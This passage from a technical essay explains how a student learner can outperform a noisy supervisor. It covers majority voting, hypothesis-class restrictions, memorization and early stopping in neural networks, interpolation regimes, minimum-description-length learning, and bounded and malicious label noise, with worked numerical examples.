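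Suppose the student takes a majority vote among the labels of the 25 nearest inputs. If those inputs all have the same correct label, the vote is wrong only when at least 13 of the 25 labels are wrong, which has a chance of about 0.04% at η = 0.2. With 1,000 labels spread between 0 and 100, the 25 nearest inputs cover about 2.5 units, so their correct labels differ only within about 1.25 units of the threshold. Even if the student were right only half the time there, its overall error would be about 1.3%.

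The vote works because nearby inputs usually have the same correct answer, which is an assumption about the true rule. Suppose an input is positive when its third decimal digit is odd. The noise rate is still 20%, so the correct label is the more likely one at each input and the problem is still identifiable. But the labels of the 25 nearest inputs now give no information about the correct answer, so the vote is wrong about half the time.

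A student whose class contained only the rules "the third decimal is odd" and "the third decimal is even" could learn this rule easily. Each label would be a vote for one or the other, and the student would pick the right rule from 25 labels with the same 0.04% chance of error. The labels and the noise assumption would be unchanged, and the only difference would be that the student's class specifies which inputs to treat as alike.

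Limiting the noise ensures that the supervisor is more likely to give the correct label than a wrong one. Restricting the class, or assuming that the rule is smooth, lets the student combine labels from different inputs to find out which label is more likely. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf write that learning requires some way to relate the labels of the training inputs to those of new ones, and that this always involves prior assumptions.

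Zhu and colleagues give an error bound in which the two jobs appear as separate terms. They measure how strongly the labels at an input favour the correct answer. For a supervisor that flips with probability η(x), this strength is 1 − 2η(x), or zero if η(x) is one half or more. Let p be the share of inputs where the strength is no greater than some level κ, let m be the number of labels, and let V measure the size of the class (for two labels, it is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension). A student that minimizes disagreements then has an expected error, beyond the best possible, of at most about

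$$p+\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{V}{m}}$$

up to a constant and logarithmic factors. This assumes that the class contains the rule that follows the supervisor's more likely label everywhere.

Adding labels or using a smaller class reduces the second term but doesn't change p. For the flipping supervisor, every input has a strength of 0.6, so p is zero for any κ below 0.6. In its rival world, p is 20%, and the student's error approaches 20% as the number of labels grows.

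Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method relying on the labels alone can guarantee an extra error below p/2, so no other such method could do much better. Even a student that could identify the doubtful inputs could only guess their correct labels.

### Why random flips don't fit a small class

The 101 thresholds combine labels so effectively because they have almost no way to reproduce random errors. Call the list of flipped labels in a sample its flip pattern. With 1,000 labels at η = 0.2, about 200 are flipped, and they could be almost any 200. The number of typical patterns is roughly 2 raised to the power mH, where m is the number of labels and H is the entropy of a single flip:

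$$H=-0.2\log_2 0.2-0.8\log_2 0.8\approx 0.722$$

That makes about 2⁷²² patterns. The thresholds can label the 1,000 inputs in at most 101 ways.

To learn the flips, the student would need a rule that differs from the true rule on the flipped inputs and nowhere else. But any two thresholds differ on a single unbroken stretch of the line, so the only errors a threshold can reproduce are those in an unbroken block that begins or ends at the true threshold, 50. The chance that some threshold matches all 1,000 labels after random flipping is about 1 in 10⁹⁷.

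The student can go wrong without a perfect match, but small mistakes are much more likely than large ones. "Positive above 55" fits the labels better than the true rule if more than half of the roughly 50 labels between 50 and 55 are flipped, and the chance of that is about one in two million. For "positive above 51", with about ten labels between 50 and 51, the chance is 0.6%.

A student that can choose any labelling at all has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ options for the same 1,000 inputs, and every flip pattern is among them. The labelling that contradicts the fewest labels is then the supervisor's own, mistakes included. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf point out that minimizing training error over all functions does not lead to the best rule even with unlimited data. (Large neural networks can also fit arbitrary labels, which makes them a harder case.)

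Angluin and Laird's bound indicates how many labels a student might need if its class of rules is unrestricted. With M possible inputs, there are 2ᴹ possible rules. For an error below 5% at η = 0.2, the bound is about 1,540 labels per possible input. That is far more than necessary, but some repetition is unavoidable because a student that learns the answer for each input separately needs several labels for each one.

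### Asking more than once

Repeated labels are the clearest case of recovery without a hypothesis class. If five people independently label the same photograph, and each is wrong with probability 0.2, the majority is wrong only 5.8% of the time. With 25 people, as with the 25 neighbours, the figure is 0.04%. This result requires no assumptions about which photographs are similar or what makes something a cat.

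By Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), if each member of a group is more likely than not to be right, and they judge independently, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member is more likely to be wrong, that chance approaches zero. Both conditions concern the supervisors' errors, so majority voting still needs the full noise assumption, even though it needs no assumption about the hypothesis class.

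Requiring independent errors is demanding. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (Heinecke and Reyzin, 2019) assumes that a worker who sees the same item again will give the same label, so the votes have to come from different workers. But different workers can make the same mistake. Suppose a tenth of the photographs are misleading, and each worker mislabels those 80% of the time and the rest 13% of the time. Each worker is then about 80% accurate overall, but the majority will usually be wrong about the misleading photographs, however many workers vote.

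Voting on each item separately also takes many labels. By Heinecke and Reyzin's bound, the majority of n votes is wrong with probability at most 2exp(−n(1 − 2η)²/2). To be 95% sure of getting all of 1,000 items right at η = 0.2, the bound calls for 59 votes on each, or 59,000 labels, and those votes would not help the student label any other item. The general bound for 101 thresholds was 18,500 labels, one per input, and the resulting rule covers every input on the line.

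Heinecke and Reyzin combine the two approaches. They use majority votes to establish the correct labels for a small set of items, and use that set to find the most accurate workers. Those workers then label many new items once each, and the student picks the rule in its class that contradicts the fewest of their labels.

Collecting several labels for each item can also distinguish between explanations that fit single labels equally well. In the earlier example, the supervisor marked 45% of the emails as spam. Either 60% were spam and the supervisor missed a quarter of them, or 45% were spam and the supervisor missed none. If three people with the supervisor's error rates label each email independently, they will disagree on roughly a third of the emails in the first case and on none in the second.

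*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) says recovery generally requires at least 2C − 1 labels per item, where C is the number of classes, so a yes-or-no question needs three. Even then, the labels would look the same if every correct answer were reversed and each error rate η became 1 − η, so recovery also requires assuming that the labellers are right more often than wrong. Most data sets have only one label per item, so the paper generates the others from each item's nearest neighbours, which again assumes that similar items have similar labels.

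### Learners that restrict no class

Another objection is that some methods can eventually learn any rule. In 1977 Charles Stone proved that the nearest-neighbour vote can do this if the number of voters grows with the sample but shrinks towards zero as a fraction of it. As von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain, the student's error then approaches the lowest possible for every distribution of inputs and labels. Learning theorists call such a method *universally consistent*.

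*On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels* (Gao, Yang and Zhou, 2016) shows that when both labels flip at random with the same probability, the nearest-neighbor vote approaches the best rule at the same rate of convergence as with correct labels.

So a student can recover the truth in the long run without excluding any rule in advance, but no sample size is guaranteed to be enough, because some rule is always too fine to learn from it. A vote among neighbours can learn the third-decimal rule once the inputs are dense enough for most neighbours to share a third decimal. For inputs between 0 and 100, that would take tens of millions of labels. A rule about the sixth decimal would take about a thousand times as many.

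*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) makes the comparison precise. It studies how fast the gap between a learner's error rate and that of the best rule in a class can shrink as labels accumulate, with no restriction on how inputs and labels are distributed. For a finite class such as the 101 thresholds, the gap can shrink exponentially. For the richest classes, a learner can still close the gap eventually, but no rate, however slow, holds for every distribution.

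The *no-free-lunch* theorems are the best-known results on learning without assumptions, and people sometimes cite them as proof that no learner is better than any other. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with bowls of oatmeal that can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A student has tasted six kinds and must predict whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four possible pairs of answers, and any prediction is entirely right in one case, half right in two and entirely wrong in one. If all four are equally likely, every student is right half the time on average.

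Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to treating all four cases as equally likely, because doing so assumes that the six bowls are no guide to the other two, which makes learning impossible from the start. They defend a weaker conclusion that does not depend on averaging over equally likely cases: for every learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. Every such learner therefore has an inductive bias.

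This supports the claim that a student needs some way to combine labels across inputs, but it has no bearing on noise. The six bowls have correct labels, and the only difficulty is labeling the two that nobody has tasted. If the theorem implied that a student cannot outdo a noisy supervisor, it would also imply that a student cannot learn from a perfect one.

### Where the noise assumption enters the student

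The student's assumption about the true rule is easy to see, because its class is a list of the rules it can choose. The assumption about noise, that η(x) is below one half, is less visible, because the student can carry out empirical risk minimization without stating it or even having a concept of noise.

Choosing the rule that contradicts the fewest labels assumes that a label is evidence for the answer it gives. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe this procedure as taking a hypothesis class as an input alongside the data, and they say that learning theory justifies preferring it to its opposite, which chooses the rule that contradicts the most labels. That is right when labels are correct or when fewer than half are randomly flipped. But with a supervisor that flips 80% of labels, the usual procedure picks one of the two worst thresholds, while the opposite one picks 50. Both procedures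 use the same hypothesis class, so the difference comes from whether they count a label as evidence for or against an answer.

The hypothesis class therefore supplies only part of the extra information. It explains how a student can combine a thousand unreliable labels into one reliable rule, but not why that rule should be the true one rather than one that fits the supervisor's errors. Any gain over the supervisor does come from inductive bias, provided that the bias includes the assumption that the more common label is correct. The student cannot test this assumption against its labels, because they would look the same if the more common label were wrong.

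## Learners that can fit any labelling

The 101 thresholds filter out random flips because no threshold can reproduce them. Large neural networks also often get close to the true rule from noisy labels, as the digit classifiers that Simplicia cites did. The same reasoning doesn't seem to explain their success, because they can reproduce any pattern of flips and so should learn the supervisor's mistakes too.

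### Networks that memorize random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how much an ordinary network can memorize. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one. They then trained several common image classifiers on the relabelled photographs, with the same settings they had used for the true labels.

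One of these, a small version of the Inception network with about 1.6 million adjustable weights, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels but only 9.8% on new images, about what guessing would give. Trained on the original labels, the same network reached 100% on the training images and 86% on new ones. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network matched 95% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. Training on random labels took longer than training on true ones, but only by a small constant factor.

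Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n inputs of d numbers each. The first d weights reduce each input to a single number, its position on a line. The other 2n weights set the positions and sizes of n bends in a graph over that line, so the graph can pass through any set of labels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so about 103,000 weights would be enough, a sixteenth of the number in the Inception network.

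*Regularizers*, adjustments to training that discourage memorization, do not explain the good results either. Inception's accuracy on new images fell only from 89% to 86% without two common regularizers. The ImageNet network still matched about 90% of the random labels when trained with regularizers.

These networks can therefore learn rules that reproduce the flipped labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them perfectly, and their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels. If networks can remove label noise, it must be because of what they learn before they fit every label, or because of which of the many perfectly fitting rules they end up with.

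### An order of preference

In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) distinguish two kinds of inductive bias: a *restriction*, which limits the rules a learner can choose, and a *preference*, which ranks them.

Suppose a student can label the line from 0 to 100 with any number of switches between positive and negative, but tries rules with fewer switches first. The true rule switches once, at 50. Matching an isolated flipped label takes two more switches, one on each side of it. With 1,000 labels at η = 0.2, neighbouring labels differ 32% of the time, so a rule that matches every label needs about 320 switches.

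If this student stops at one switch, it finds a threshold near 50, as the restricted student did. If it keeps adding switches until its rule fits every label, it gives each new input the label of one of its two neighbours, so it will be wrong about 20% of the time, like the nearest-neighbour student.

### Patterns before exceptions

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which reduces the loss by adjusting the weights in many small steps. One pass through the training data is an *epoch*. Networks often learn broad patterns before individual exceptions.

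Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 after randomizing between 20% and 80% of the labels. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted the training labels, then fell as they fitted the random ones. The researchers also measured the share of images so close to a boundary between two answers that an imperceptible change to the image would alter the prediction. That share rose sharply as the networks began to fit the random labels.

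In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) explain why this happens. They flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels and found that a network first gave the correct answer for many of the mislabelled images, and only later learned the wrong labels. They prove that the same happens with a simple linear classifier that separates two clouds of points, so it is not limited to deep networks.

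In their analysis, each example pushes on the weights in proportion to the gap between the model's prediction and the label. For example, 100 similar images might share the same correct answer, with 80 labelled correctly and 20 labelled wrongly. At first the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so every image pushes equally hard and the 80 correct labels outweigh the 20 wrong ones. As the probability of the correct answer rises, the correct labels push less and the wrong ones push more. The two groups balance at a probability of 0.8, since 80 × 0.2 = 20 × 0.8.

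If the model had to treat the images alike, it would stop there, with the correct answer for all 100. But the images differ in their details, and each wrong label now has four times as strong an effect on training as each correct one. Memorization starts because the model can still reduce its loss by associating the wrong answers with the details of the mislabelled images.

The early phase depends on most labels being correct. If 80 of the 100 labels were wrong in the same way, the model would learn the wrong answer first.

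Many methods for training on noisy labels rely on this order. They treat a small loss early in training as a sign that a label is correct, an assumption that *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls a cornerstone of the field. Liu and colleagues instead keep a running record of the model's predictions and add a term to the loss that rewards agreement with it, which counteracts the influence of the wrong labels.

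*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports when small networks learn the correct answers and when they memorize the wrong labels. With 20% of the labels corrupted, the networks predicted the correct answer for 96% of the mislabelled examples after five epochs. With 80% corrupted, they still did so for 83%. Accuracy on new data peaked between epochs 3 and 6, and memorization began at around epochs 10 to 12. By epoch 200, the networks had memorized at least 96% of the wrong labels.

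Language models can go through the same phases. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained them on arithmetic problems that included some wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models first learned to add, and only then began to memorize the wrong sums. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites work in which the language model BERT went through similar phases of fitting, settling and memorization when fine-tuned on noisy labels. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning methods that train only a small set of additional weights withstand 20–60% label noise better than full fine-tuning. The suggested reason is that these methods leave the model less room to memorize, which amounts to restricting the class again.

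The kind of mistake also matters. According to *Shape of Thought* (2025), earlier experiments by Havrilla and Iyer found that language models tolerate many isolated slips in worked solutions, such as a single miscalculation, but only a few errors that corrupt every later step.

A neural-network student doesn't always learn the true rule before it memorizes wrong labels, however. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks memorized wrong labels faster than they learned correct ones on arithmetic tasks. The same happened early in training with a three-layer network on handwritten digits. In both cases every training step used the whole data set, and the proposed explanation is that a wrong label can then influence the network more than a correct one from the start. This explanation can't be complete, because Liu and colleagues' theorem also assumes that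 each step uses all the data.

### When stopping early provably works

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, give conditions under which the true rule does come first. Their theorem covers a wide network with one hidden layer, and it makes two main assumptions about the data:

- The inputs form tight, separate clusters, and all inputs in a cluster have the same correct label.
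- In every cluster, the share of wrong labels is at most δ/8. Here each class is a number between −1 and 1, and δ is the smallest gap between two classes.

With two classes at −1 and 1, δ is 2 and up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster can be wrong. With ten evenly spaced classes, the limit is 2.8%. If the conditions hold, then with high probability the network will, at some point early in training, give the correct answer for every input in every cluster, including the training inputs with wrong labels.

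The proof relies on how far the weights must move. A small change in the weights is enough to shift the predictions for a whole cluster, but giving different answers to two nearly identical inputs takes a large change, because the network has to magnify the tiny difference between them. The required change grows roughly in proportion to δ/ε₀, where ε₀ limits how far apart the two inputs are. If training stops while the weights are still close to their starting point, they cannot have moved far enough for the network to memorize the exceptions.

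This theorem doesn't require random errors. An adversary could choose them, as long as they remained a small enough minority in every cluster. The first condition excludes the third-decimal rule, and the second excludes the shifted supervisor if any cluster lies between 50 and 70.

Early stopping can work in practice even where the theorem doesn't apply. Li and colleagues trained a network with 4.8 million weights on 50,000 handwritten digits after randomizing half the labels. When they stopped training early, the network gave the correct digit for nearly all the training images.

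The student still has to know when to stop, but with random flips it does not need clean labels for this. It can set aside some of its noisy labels and measure how often the network contradicts them after each epoch. The ranking formula applies to these labels, so the epoch with the lowest disagreement rate is also, up to sampling error, the one with the lowest true error. (Early stopping also plays a part in some theorems on weak-to-strong learning.)

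### When training continues to a perfect fit

A rule that matches every training label *interpolates* the data. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sort learners by what happens to their error on new inputs as the number of noisy labels grows without limit. The fit is benign if the error approaches the lowest possible, tempered if it settles somewhere above that but is still better than guessing, and catastrophic if the student ends up no better than guessing. (When the labels are real numbers, a catastrophic error grows without limit.)

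They work out when each case occurs in *kernel regression*, a method that predicts a number for a new input by combining the training labels according to a measure of similarity, the kernel. A kernel can be broken down into a series of patterns, usually from broad to fine. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, which indicates how readily the method uses it. The outcome depends on how quickly the eigenvalues shrink:

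| Fit | Eigenvalue of the i-th pattern | Error on new noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1/(i logᵅ i), with α > 1 | σ², the lowest possible |
| Tempered | 1/iᵅ, with α > 1 | ασ² |
| Catastrophic | 1/i^(log i), or shrinking faster | grows without limit |

Here σ² is the variance of the noise and the error is the mean squared error. If the eigenvalues shrink slowly, the method can combine many fine patterns into a narrow spike that fits a wrong label and leaves other predictions almost unchanged. If they shrink fast, it has to exaggerate broad patterns to fit the same label, which distorts predictions for distant inputs.

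The Laplace kernel, a common choice, has α = 1 + 1/d for inputs with d dimensions, so with ten dimensions interpolation adds about a tenth of the noise variance to the error. The Gaussian kernel, also a common choice, is catastrophic. These results rest on approximations from statistical physics, but the simulations matched them.

All of these kernels become benign if the method includes a *ridge* penalty, which lets it miss the training labels slightly so that it can learn a smoother rule. So the same preference for smooth rules can be harmless or disastrous, depending on whether the method also allows for noise.

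For neural networks, Mallinar and colleagues relied on experiments, training image classifiers to tell zeros from ones in photographs of house numbers after flipping some of the training labels. With early stopping, the error on correctly labelled test images approached zero as the training set grew. When training continued to a perfect fit, the error settled at a level that rose roughly linearly with the share of flipped labels, so flipping another 10% of the labels added about 10 percentage points of error. At η = 0.2, a student trained to a perfect fit is wrong about as often as its supervisor.

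*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves that this middle outcome also holds for the smallest network that fits all the noisy labels, and for a network picked at random from those that fit them. The proof requires many more examples than the square of the input dimension, and inputs that almost never repeat.

A perfect fit to wrong labels can do less harm than this. The language models in *Reason to Rote* reproduced nearly all the wrong sums they had memorized and still answered nearly all new sums correctly. They seem to have stored the wrong answers without damaging their ability to add.

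### The shortest program that fits every label

These students may do badly only because their preferences are crude. Scientists often favour the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, and a student could do the same by choosing the shortest computer program that reproduces all of its labels. Manoj and Srebro (2023) work out what such a student would learn in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*. No computer could carry out this search in general, but the result shows how much a preference for simplicity can achieve by itself.

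With 1,000 labels at η = 0.2, about 200 are wrong. One program that fits all 1,000 labels contains the true rule and a list of the exceptions. This program would be nearly perfect on new inputs, since hardly any of them would be on the list. But the list is long, at about 6,000 bits if each input takes 30 bits to write down.

A much shorter program contains the true rule and a function that scrambles each input and reverses the rule's answer for about 20% of inputs, seemingly at random. A number called the seed determines which 20%. The student looks for a seed that reverses exactly the 200 answers it needs to reverse and leaves the other 800 alone. About one seed in 2⁷²² does this, so the program must store a seed of about 722 bits. This length follows from the same entropy, 0.722 bits per label, that gave the number of typical flip patterns.

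The function also reverses about 20% of the answers on new inputs, where it has no labels to match. Manoj and Srebro prove that the shortest program behaves this way, whatever its form. Encoding the flips takes up nearly all of its extra length, which leaves almost no room for information about which inputs were in the sample. The program therefore has to treat new inputs like training inputs. Since it contradicts the true rule on a share η of the training inputs, it does so on about the same share of new ones.

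As the number of labels grows, the student's true error approaches η. By the ranking formula, its disagreement rate with new noisy labels approaches

$$2\eta(1-\eta)$$

At η = 0.2, the true error is 20% and the disagreement rate is 32%. The student's program contains the true rule, but the student is no more accurate than its supervisor.

To do better, the student must be willing to leave some labels unexplained. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, study a student that minimizes

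$$\lambda\times(\text{length of the rule})+(\text{bits needed to say which labels it contradicts})$$

When λ is close to zero, the student fits every label. When λ is 1, it minimizes the total length of the rule and the corrections. In the example, the true rule needs about 722 bits of corrections. The shortest program that fits every label needs none but is about 722 bits longer than the true rule, so the two are almost tied at λ = 1. A larger λ clearly favours the true rule.

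With λ = 1, the student eventually recovers the true rule if the errors are random flips, though no single number of labels is enough for every problem. If the errors can follow any pattern, the student can end up contradicting 39% of new labels when the best rule contradicts 20%. Letting λ grow with the square root of the number of labels lowers the limit to 20%.

The method fails at both extremes of λ. If λ is zero and the programming language is badly suited to the problem, the student can contradict nearly every new label, even though a short rule would contradict only 20% of them. If λ is more than ten times the number of labels, the student can choose the same rule whatever the labels are, even if that rule is barely better than guessing.

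### Restrictions and preferences compared

A preference has much the same effect as a restriction. It comes from outside the labels, it guides how the student generalizes from one input to another, and it helps only if it suits the true rule. The rule "positive if the third decimal is odd" takes one short line of code, but it switches between positive and negative about 100,000 times as the input goes from 0 to 100. A student that prefers short programs would try it early, while one that prefers few switches would treat its pattern as noise. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the general point that a rule's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, so a preference for simple rules is a substantive assumption about the problem.

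They also see an important difference between using a small class and preferring some rules among those that fit perfectly. When a class is small enough for the number of labels, its best rule will contradict about the same share of new labels as of training labels, whether or not the class contains the true rule. A student with a bad class can therefore see from its training labels that something is wrong. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for a preference among rules that all fit perfectly. A student that interpolates always has a disagreement rate of zero on its training labels, even though at η = 0.2 every rule contradicts at least 20% of new labels.

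This is a good objection to interpolation, but not to preferences in general. Classical theory already includes students that rank rules by simplicity and contradict some labels to get a simpler rule, and these have guarantees too. Zhu and Srebro's student with a growing λ is one of them. For label noise, the more important distinction seems to be whether the student contradicts some of its labels. The restricted student must, because its class can't fit them all. A student with an unrestricted class needs a penalty, a stopping point or something else that keeps it from fitting them all.

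Neural networks' gains over the supervisor therefore also come from inductive bias. Their order of preference replaces the hypothesis class, but they still need the assumption that the more common label is correct. The flipping supervisor's labels would look exactly the same if the true threshold were 70. In that case, a network that learns the broad pattern first would still learn "positive above 50", and stopping early would not help.

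## Errors that depend on the input but leave the right label more likely

The flipping supervisor is equally unreliable on every input, but few real supervisors are. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is easier to misread than a sharp one. Similarly, someone sorting email is more likely to mislabel a convincing phishing message than an advert for cheap watches. Errors that depend on the input do not by themselves prevent recovery. If each input has one correct answer out of two, the true rule still fits the labels best as long as the correct label is more likely than the wrong one for every input.

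### When the noise rate varies

As before, η(x) is the probability that the supervisor's label at input x is wrong. A rule that is right at x contradicts the label with probability η(x), and a rule that is wrong there contradicts it with probability 1 − η(x). Being wrong at x therefore adds 1 − 2η(x) to the chance of a contradiction. Averaging over all inputs gives

$$\text{disagreement rate}=\text{average of }\eta(x)\;+\;\text{average of }(1-2\eta(x))\,w(x)$$

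where w(x) is 1 if the rule is wrong at x and 0 if it is right. If η(x) is the same everywhere, this is the ranking formula for random flips.

The first average is the same for every rule. If η(x) is below one half everywhere, the second average is zero for the true rule and positive for any rule that is wrong on a nonzero share of the inputs. The true rule therefore has the lowest disagreement rate, and a student with enough labels will choose it or one close to it. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) states the general result that when the noise depends only on the input, a student that minimizes its disagreement with the noisy labels also approaches the best classifier for the correct labels.

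However, the formula no longer ranks the other rules correctly. Suppose the supervisor is wrong 45% of the time on inputs between 50 and 60, and 5% of the time elsewhere. The true rule, "positive above 50", contradicts 9% of the labels. "Positive above 45" has a true error of 5% and contradicts 13.5%. "Positive above 60" has a true error of 10% but contradicts only 10%, because its mistakes fall where the labels are least reliable. A student that had to choose between 45 and 60 would pick 60, the worse rule. The student therefore can't safely drop the realizability assumption, which it didn't need when the flips were random.

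The student's lowest disagreement rate also doesn't show how unreliable the worst labels are. It estimates the average of η(x), which is 9% here, while the standard guarantee on the number of labels depends on the maximum, which is 45%.

### Bounded noise and malicious noise

Under *bounded noise*, also called Massart noise, the probability η(x) that an input x is mislabeled can vary with x but never exceeds a fixed bound η_b below one half. A rule with a true error of ε then contradicts at least ε(1 − 2η_b) more of the labels than the true rule does. Angluin and Laird's proof relies only on this gap, so their sample bound still holds with η_b in place of η.

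The result holds even against an adversary that can tamper only with labels chosen at random. In *malicious classification noise*, a separate coin toss for each example gives the adversary access to the label with probability η, again below one half. The adversary can then flip the label or leave it alone, and can base that choice on the earlier examples and what it did to them.

Diochnos presents a theorem by Sloan that this noise requires no more labels than random flips. If the adversary flips every label it is allowed to flip, the result is ordinary random noise, and with enough labels the true rule very probably has fewer contradictions than any bad rule. If the adversary then takes back some of its flips, the true rule loses one contradiction for each. A bad rule also loses one if it is right on that input, but gains one if it is wrong. The true rule's lead therefore either stays the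 same or grows by two each time. For the 101 thresholds at η = 0.2, the earlier figure of 18,500 labels is still enough.

Diochnos remarks that "malicious" is a slightly paradoxical name for noise that usually leaves fewer wrong labels than random flips do. The adversary is weak because it can't choose which labels it gets a chance to corrupt. If it could choose after seeing all the labels, it could move the student's threshold from 50 to 55 by flipping just over half of the labels between those two points, or about 2.5% of the total. An adversary that gets its chances at random can't do this even with a 49% chance at each label, because it can corrupt only about 49% of the labels between 50 and 55.

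Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, also describe bounded noise in terms of an adversary that, with probability η, gets the chance to flip a label. If the adversary ignores earlier examples and flips the label at x with probability q(x) when it has the chance, the noise rate at x is ηq(x), which is never above η.

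### Crossing one half

Suppose the noise rate η is 0.05 on easy inputs and 0.45 on hard ones. An unrestricted student learns the answer for each group of similar inputs separately, by majority vote. After n labels, the correct answer leads by n(1 − 2η) votes on average, while random variation in the lead typically grows with √n. Each label adds 0.9 votes to the expected lead on easy inputs, nine times as much as the 0.1 it adds on hard ones. By the usual bound, the student therefore needs 9² = 81 times as many labels on the hard inputs.

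For 95% confidence, Heinecke and Reyzin's bound on majority votes gives 10 labels for an easy group and 738 for a hard one. (The exact numbers are 1 and about 270. The bound is too cautious in both cases, but more so for the easy inputs.)

Now raise the noise rate on the hard inputs from 0.45 to 0.55. The supervisor's overall accuracy hardly changes if these inputs are uncommon, but more labels now make the student worse:

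| Labels in the group | Chance of the right answer, η = 0.05 | η = 0.45 | η = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 55% | 45% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 69% | 31% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

With a single label, the student does only slightly worse at an error rate of 0.55 than at 0.45. With 1,001 labels, it is almost certain to be right at 0.45 and almost certain to be wrong at 0.55.

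A student restricted to threshold rules may still learn the correct rule. Suppose the noise rate is 0.55 for the hard inputs, which lie between 80 and 100, and 0.05 elsewhere. The correct rule, "positive above 50", still contradicts fewer labels than any other threshold. To match the supervisor's errors above 80, a threshold rule would also have to be wrong on everything between 50 and 80, where the labels are reliable. The reliable labels on the easy inputs therefore lead the student to label the hard ones correctly.

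If the hard inputs lie between 50 and 70 instead, the class gives no such protection. At a noise rate of 0.45, "positive above 50" matches the supervisor's labels more often than "positive above 70" does, by two percentage points. At 0.55 it matches them less often by the same margin, so the student picks "positive above 70" and is wrong on a fifth of all inputs. A noise rate below one half everywhere is therefore enough for recovery, but it isn't always necessary, because a student with a restricted class can tolerate some inputs on which the supervisor is usually wrong, depending on where they are.

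### Relative signal strength

Zhu and colleagues' error bound, which separates the inputs that more labels can fix from those they can't, uses a quantity that they call *relative signal strength*. For yes-or-no labels, let s(x) be the probability that the true answer at x is positive, and let t(x) be the probability that the supervisor's label is positive. The relative signal strength is

$$\frac{t(x)-\tfrac12}{s(x)-\tfrac12}$$

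or zero if this is negative. It compares how clearly the supervisor's labels favour one answer with how clearly the truth does. For an input with a single correct answer, it reduces to the earlier 1 − 2η(x).

The definition also covers inputs with no single correct answer, such as emails with the same features of which only some are spam. Take the supervisor that misses a quarter of the spam and never marks a legitimate email. If 90% of the emails with certain features are spam, it marks 67.5% of them, so the strength is (0.675 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5), or about 0.44. If 60% are spam, the same supervisor marks only 45%, so the wrong label becomes more likely and the strength is zero.

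The bound comes from splitting the inputs by whether the strength is above some level κ. Where it is, choosing the worse answer raises the disagreement rate by more than κ times as much as it raises the true error. The student's extra true error on these inputs is therefore at most 1/κ times the gap between its disagreement rate and the lowest possible rate. The other inputs make up a share p of the total, so they can add at most p. The bound holds for every κ at once, so the student can be trained without choosing one.

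Suppose 80% of inputs are easy, with a strength of 0.9, and 20% are hard, with a strength of 0.1. If we set κ just below 0.1, every input counts as learnable, but the bound multiplies the sampling error by 10. If we set κ just below 0.9, the multiplier is only about 1.1, but the bound allows 20% extra error for the hard inputs. The higher κ gives the better guarantee when labels are scarce, and the lower κ when they are plentiful. If the noise rate on the hard inputs rises to 0.55, their strength is zero, and no choice of κ removes the extra 20%.

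The noise rate can also get arbitrarily close to one half, which is plausible for borderline cases. Suppose η(x) is one half at the true threshold of 50 and falls steadily to zero at 0 and 100. The supervisor is then wrong 25% of the time overall. Every input except 50 has a noise rate below one half, but no fixed bound below one half covers them all, so this isn't bounded noise. It satisfies a weaker condition, Tsybakov noise, which limits how many inputs have a noise rate close to one half. The rule "positive above 55" contradicts only 0.25 percentage points more of the labels than the true rule does. If the same 25% of errors were spread evenly, the gap would be 2.5 points. The student can still recover the true rule, but Zhu and colleagues' general bound guarantees only that its error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, up to logarithmic factors.

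### When ignoring the noise is the best policy

A student that minimizes disagreements with its labels does not try to find or discount bad ones. Zhu and colleagues prove that this is nearly the best approach for a student that knows only how common the weak inputs are and how strong the signal is elsewhere. In the worst case, another method could at most halve the p term in the bound and improve the rest by a constant and logarithmic factors.

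A student that knows more about its supervisor can do better. If it knows that the supervisor misses exactly a quarter of the spam, it can divide the 45% of emails marked as spam by 0.75, recover the true 60%, and predict "spam".

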